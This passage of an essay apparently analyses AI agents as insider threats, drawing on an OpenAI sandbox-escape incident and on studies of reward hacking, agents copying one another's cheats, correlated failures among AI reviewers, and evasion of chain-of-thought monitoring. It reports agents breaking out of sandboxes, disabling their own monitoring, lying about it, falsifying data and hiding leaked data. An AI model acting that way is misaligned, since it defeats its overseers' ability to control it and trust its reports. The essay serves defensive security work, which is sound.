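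The pursuit of a score is not a very comforting explanation, because OpenAI found that its training had encouraged it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in one run agents also probed off-limits infrastructure more often.

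The motive still matters for predicting what agents will do next. An agent that is only trying to get a passing score should stop once it has one, but one that has learned to gather access or help other agents may continue. Researchers could test this by giving the same model tasks it can solve and leaving a forbidden route open, but OpenAI has cut off access to the model. Developers can design a sandbox without knowing the motive, because a closed exit stops an agent either way. This is much of the case for treating models as insiders.

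### Controls that do not fail together

OpenAI concludes that each security aim needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust. In July, the barriers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another depended on the same package service, so both failed when that service did (a common-cause failure).

Suppose an agent has a one in 100 chance of getting through any one barrier, and a company launches 20,000 agents.

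one barrier: 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 agents expected to escape

three independent barriers: 20,000 × 0.01³ = 0.02 agents expected to escape

With three independent barriers, the company could repeat the test about 50 times before it should expect one escape. If all three depend on one service, it should again expect 200 escapes per test. These figures are invented, and they assume that agents work alone. If one agent shares how it got through a barrier, all the others become more likely to escape, so separating the agents from one another protects every other barrier.

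OpenAI is redesigning its research systems on the assumption that any single program, service or machine may be compromised. It has completed some of the changes and is still working on others:

- High-risk agents may have no direct or indirect route to the internet, apart from a cached copy of web content for specific work.
- They must run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of computers.
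- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can reach, and preventing programs from changing their own network boundaries.
- It is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and using its own models to attack its defences regularly.
- It is extending the monitoring of written reasoning, with the aim of covering every model that has access to tools.
- A new procedure will set out which behaviour staff must report and who can stop a test.
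- It is training models against unauthorised access and cheating, and testing them for both even when it does not plan to release them.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that timetable, the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by about 13:03. According to OpenAI's record, the 956 secrets were read at 14:43, more than an hour and a half later.

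The rule works only if false alarms are very rare. If OpenAI ran a million agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly paged staff about one in 10,000 of them, staff would get 100 false pages a day, or one every 14 minutes, and would have half an hour to clear each. They would soon have to pause a lot of harmless research or start dismissing alarms quickly, as the on-call staff did in June.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though an incident is easier to catch after it has been studied. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and he was surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to do it. The agents in July also made detection easy by writing down what they were doing.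 They seemed to think the scorer would not read their reasoning, and a model that expected a monitor to read it might write less.

OpenAI also relies on its own models for several of the new controls, including the automated attacks on its defences and the review of risky actions. If those models share a blind spot with the agents they are checking, the controls may fail together, however well OpenAI separates its networks. Controls are also of little use if an agent can alter them, and the agents of 19 July had already obtained credentials for the monitoring tool. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two more cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of those agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

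## How AI models differ from human insiders

Unlike a corrupt employee, OpenAI's agents had no career to lose. They also wrote down what they were doing, and hundreds of them did it at once. These differences change how well each safeguard works. The table includes the types of safeguard from the earlier cases and adds deterrence, the fear of being caught and punished.

| Safeguard | Outsider | Employee | AI model |
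|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Does not apply, since the attacker never asks for access | Examines a past that may look clean | Changes form: a model has no life history, but developers can test it thousands of times |
| Least privilege | Limits what a stolen account opens | Limits theft, except of what the job requires | Stronger if permissions change with each task; weaker if agents pool their access |
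| Two-person approval | The attacker must control two accounts | The employee needs a corrupt or careless partner | Weaker if the approvers are copies or similar models |
| Monitoring | Looks for behaviour unusual for the account | Must pick out harm within ordinary work, and intrudes on privacy | Stronger while models write out their reasoning; weaker if they leave it out or act faster than staff can respond |
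| Deterrence | Weak against attackers abroad | Works on people who fear detection | Mostly lost |
| Hard limits | Work | Work | Work, if the model cannot alter them |
| Recovery | Staff can expel the intruder but not retrieve copied data | The company can dismiss the employee, who keeps what they know | Stronger while the company holds the only copy; very weak once a copy is outside |

### Limits that apply to everyone

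Of the defenses against human insiders, hard limits carry over best to AI models because they do not depend on who is acting. A cap on the rate of outgoing data applies equally to a foreign intelligence service, a bribed engineer and a misaligned model, and defenders do not have to work out which of them is sending the data.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrate the difference between a limit and an instruction. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked internet targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

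The clearer instruction is worth using because it cut the rate by a factor of 30. But at 0.4%, 20,000 runs would still produce about 80 attacks, whereas a machine with no internet connection would produce none. The real rate may be lower, because Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Few employees could do that. A limit is only hard if the model cannot change it, so a limit that exists only in software is less dependable against such a model. This is a reason to prefer limits in hardware or to leave out the connection entirely.

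### Tests in place of a life history

Testing takes the place of vetting for a model, and a test can be repeated thousands of times. Apollo Research ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. It did so in 17 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in at Hugging Face, had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

Developers can also restage a past failure, whereas the FBI could not rerun 1979 to find out whether a stricter rule would have stopped Robert Hanssen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

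There are reasons to give these results less weight, though. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting, and in 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI also had strong reason after July to correct the fault that the restaged test checks for, so a score of zero is weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

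Testing is efficient because copies of a model share the same weights. A company with 5,000 agents running on one model can examine that model once, but would have to vet 5,000 employees separately. This works only if agents behave the same in a team as they do alone.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

AI models may not differ from human insiders. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and predictions of each one before running it.

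Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code aimed at particular ones. If the agent could not finish the task properly, it was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

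Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a shared file, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. They ran on the same model as the agents that had worked alone, and had the same rule against cheating. Further experiments varied what the agents saw:

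| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on review. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they also learn the method from the file, since the cheat was the only code in view that passed. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still read the method. Deleting rejected work from the shared file might help, but Vaid has not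 tested this.

A team also doesn't need an example to start cheating. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and instructions without it.

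Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. With one warning in the team's chat, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat carried no label and 82% when the file marked it as accepted. Starting a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, but the rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. It was 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. A company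 can start a new agent for every task, but it cannot clear an employee's memory of what colleagues got away with.

These were small cheats on one type of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. People also break rules more readily when they see others do it, so AI agents differ from human staff partly in degree. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so the effect also occurs outside programming exercises.

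### Two approvers with one flaw

Two-person approval stops a harmful request only if at least one of the approvers rejects it. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of being bad, meaning that they would let a harmful request through.

independent approvers: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases

copies that share one flaw: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or once in 100 cases

If two approvers are copies of one model and share a flaw, the second is bad whenever the first is, so it adds no protection. This is a common-cause failure, and it also makes many pairs fail together. If each human approver independently has a 1% chance of being bad, a company with 200 separate pairs should expect 0.02 bad pairs, and one bad pair would leave the other 199 sound. If all 200 pairs instead run on one model that has a 1% chance of such a flaw, there is a 1% chance that every pair is bad and a 99% chance that none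 are.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers make the same mistake. If both have the same chance of error, p, it becomes:

chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if their errors always coincide. With p at 1%, the results are:

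| Correlation between errors | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.26 | About 1 in 370 |
| 0.36 | About 1 in 270 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

The two middle values come from the study, which tested 15 models on whether statements were true and read their judgements from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The study gives only limited support for applying these values to an approver with a 1% error rate, but doing so shows how much a moderate correlation reduces the benefit of a second opinion. At 0.26, both approvers fail together about 27 times as often as independent ones would.

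### Whether different models restore independence

Mixing model families made little practical difference in that study. Two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. Under another reading of the judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

Larger comparisons also suggest that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. If that pattern continues, models will become better individual checkers but less independent of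 one another.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how the two sentences in each of a set of pairs were related, then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to.

independent votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The AI judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. People are not fully independent either, but Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people was worth four to six independent votes on the same questions.

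A company that uses different models to review requests can catch more harmful ones by giving each model a veto instead of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If any reviewer can block a harmful request, only one of them has to notice the harm. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers independently objected to 2% of harmless requests, together they would block about 26% of them.

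The 98.4% probably also overstates how well the veto would work, because it was measured on multiple-choice questions, and reviewing an agent's code is much more like an open-ended task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that they almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question, but sometimes all failed on the same open-ended mathematics or code problem. On the open-ended problems, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models also understated how often all of them would fail, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

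All of these studies measure mistakes. A designer who assumes compromise also worries that two approvers will be willing to let the same harm through. Models seem to differ more in that willingness than in which questions they get wrong. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat that OpenAI's models copied often. This result supports choosing approvers from different companies, though it is hard to know in advance which model will be the honest one. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

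Copies of the same model can show different flaws in different roles. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was gpt-5.6-luna, the same model that cheated readily as a worker. It may have judged better as a reviewer because it had no test of its own to pass. This suggests that a copy can catch ordinary cheating, but a reviewer that shared a worker's hidden aim might approve the requests that served that aim.

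Different models are therefore worth using, but a company should not multiply their error rates as if the models failed independently. It can measure how often they fail together by giving them known harmful requests, and have a human approve the few actions that could do the most damage.

### Nothing to lose

Hanssen said that a serious risk of detection would have kept him from spying. A model has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, so the risk of detection gives it little reason to refrain. Vaid came close to testing deterrence with a note about an audit, which told agents that the system had reversed a teammate's acceptance and penalised the teammate. After reading it, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96% in the same experiment. The note announced the reversal and the penalty together, so the penalty may not have caused any of the drop.

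Developers can penalise a model through training, but Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising particular content in a model's written reasoning can lead it to hide bad intentions instead of giving up the behaviour. Punishment can have the same effect on people, but an employer who dismisses a dishonest employee is no longer training them to hide their dishonesty better.

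Dismissing an AI agent is also harder in one respect. A company that dismisses one of 100 engineers loses 1% of its engineering staff, but if one of 100 agents running on the same model misbehaves, the company has reason to distrust all 100. Managers who depend on those agents may find excuses for the first offence.

A company needs much less evidence to stop a model than to accuse a person. Pausing a harmless agent wastes some time and computing power, but it puts no innocent employee under suspicion. Developers can also test their models every day with decoys and staged opportunities to misbehave, which few employees would tolerate.

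### Many copies, many attempts

Large numbers of agents give a hostile model more attempts, but they also give the company more chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor detects 10% of attempts at sabotage. A spy who tries once has a 90% chance of escaping notice. If 50 copies of a model each try once, the chance that nobody notices any of them is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

The company will almost certainly catch one copy, and since the copies share their weights, it then has reason to stop them all. But on average, about nine attempts will succeed before the first detection. The company may still act in time if the harm builds up gradually, as when agents slow down research, but detection comes too late if a single success is enough to do the harm, as when an agent publishes a secret.

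*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* describes another advantage for the defender: a company can monitor a model at all times and so may be able to keep it from learning about new attacks, whereas a human spy can study them at home. This advantage shrinks if agents can share what they discover, as agents at OpenAI did.

Speed is a clearer advantage for the model. In July, agents read hundreds of OpenAI's secrets before staff began to stop the test. Software that automatically pauses an agent after certain actions can respond in time, but a response that requires a meeting would come too late.

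### Permissions for one task

AI could also make narrow permissions easier to set up. *Access to powerful AI* argues that detailed permissions are rare partly because they are tedious to write. Its example is SELinux, a set of security tools for Linux that few people outside the military use because they are so annoying to set up. An AI model could write a hundred lines of permissions for a single program, find out what it had missed and try again. The dispute over how much access AI workers need is partly about whether this will work in practice.

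The same essay proposes taking dangerous powers away from employees altogether. An administrator would describe a task in plain English, and an AI system would carry it out. This makes it harder for a corrupt administrator to slip in a harmful command, but the AI system then holds the powers the administrator used to have. A reader objects in the comments that attackers would focus on the AI guards, which could grant them access and wipe the records. The essay sets aside models that might sabotage the security measures, so its case is strongest for AI that the company has good reason to trust.

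Separate permissions achieve little if agents can pool what they learn. If ten agents can each read a different tenth of a company's files, a shared message board would let every agent learn what is in all of them. Employees can pool secrets too, but they have to find one another and risk asking. A company that wants least privilege for its agents therefore has to control the channels between them as well as their access to files.

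### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes while it works and may need in order to do the work. Employers have nothing like this for their staff. The FBI, for example, had only Hanssen's own explanation of why he needed password-breaking software.

The subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". The early evidence was good. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) that people could generally follow the reasoning of several leading models, and that it contained most of what a reader would need to reach the same answer. The study did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor.

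That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported tests in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Asking a model afterwards whether it had done anything suspicious also helped, but mainly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying. The replies alone were less revealing, as interviews with human insiders can be. Models also seemed largely unable to disguise their reasoning. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking could control its reasoning as instructed in only 0.3% of long examples, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

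Six months later, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra. The model tends to write shorter reasoning that omits the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost none. It can complete far more tasks than its predecessors without any written reasoning, and it is much better at controlling what it writes. In one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and sometimes escaped detection as a result. When OpenAI prompted it to underperform on purpose, it could also do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this.

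Other evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside innocent-looking text, so a harmful plan that requires long reasoning should still leave some of that reasoning readable. Most of the gap between Astra and Sol disappeared when Astra wrote at greater length. The findings on evasion come mainly from tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

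OpenAI cites Astra's better behaviour as its reason for releasing the model despite the decline in monitoring. That is reasonable as a judgement of the overall risk, but better behaviour does not replace monitoring. A company needs monitoring most when it is wrong about a model's behaviour, and weaker monitoring makes that error harder to discover.

Monitoring actions became somewhat easier with Astra. In one test, both Astra and Sol leaked confidential figures. Sol hid them in places such as image data and the first letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI says Astra scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding the figures, and that it was no less inclined to hide them.

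Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- Writing the text helps the model to calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words.

No single test detects all three. Rewording the reasoning, for example, can expose a hidden code, because the model performs worse when the exact words change, but it does not expose a justification written after the fact. People also give tidy explanations for decisions they made on other grounds, as Martin and Mercer point out, so unfaithful reasoning does not make a model worse than an employee. The danger is that staff will trust the model's reasoning more than an employee's account.

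A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the study's main model, the jury agreed with human experts 42% of the time. Marking every analysis "correct" would have matched the experts 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

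In a second study, Li and colleagues found that a monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer, although they could not establish whether the written reasoning was faithful. A simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Developers therefore have to measure how often a monitor catches the behaviour they care about, and whether reading the reasoning works better than watching actions.

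Outsiders can't easily check how well chain-of-thought monitoring works. Davies and Bearman proposed five indicators, including how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published all five. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning. A company that assumes compromise can reasonably stop an agent because of a suspicious passage in its reasoning, but shouldn't give an agent more access just because its reasoning looks clean.

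### When the thief is also the loot

A company can recover from a misbehaving model in ways that are impossible with a person. It can pause every copy, go back to an earlier version, or replay the same task with one detail changed to find out what caused the behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until staff had corrected it. An employer who suspended a whole department would lose some of its people and could not return the rest to an earlier state.

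A company can pause a model, read its reasoning and change its permissions only while it controls the computers the model runs on. It loses these powers over any copy the model makes of itself on outside computers. An employee who steals model weights takes the company's property to someone else, but a model that copies itself out is stealing its own weights. The copy keeps the model's abilities, and whoever controls the computers it runs on can make more copies, whereas an employee who flees is still one person, whom the police may be able to arrest.

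Until a model gets out, the outbound bandwidth limit hinders it as it would any thief of the weights. OpenAI has also begun encrypting saved versions of Astra and restricting access to them. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, so OpenAI has to keep the key where neither the model nor any agent working with it can get it.
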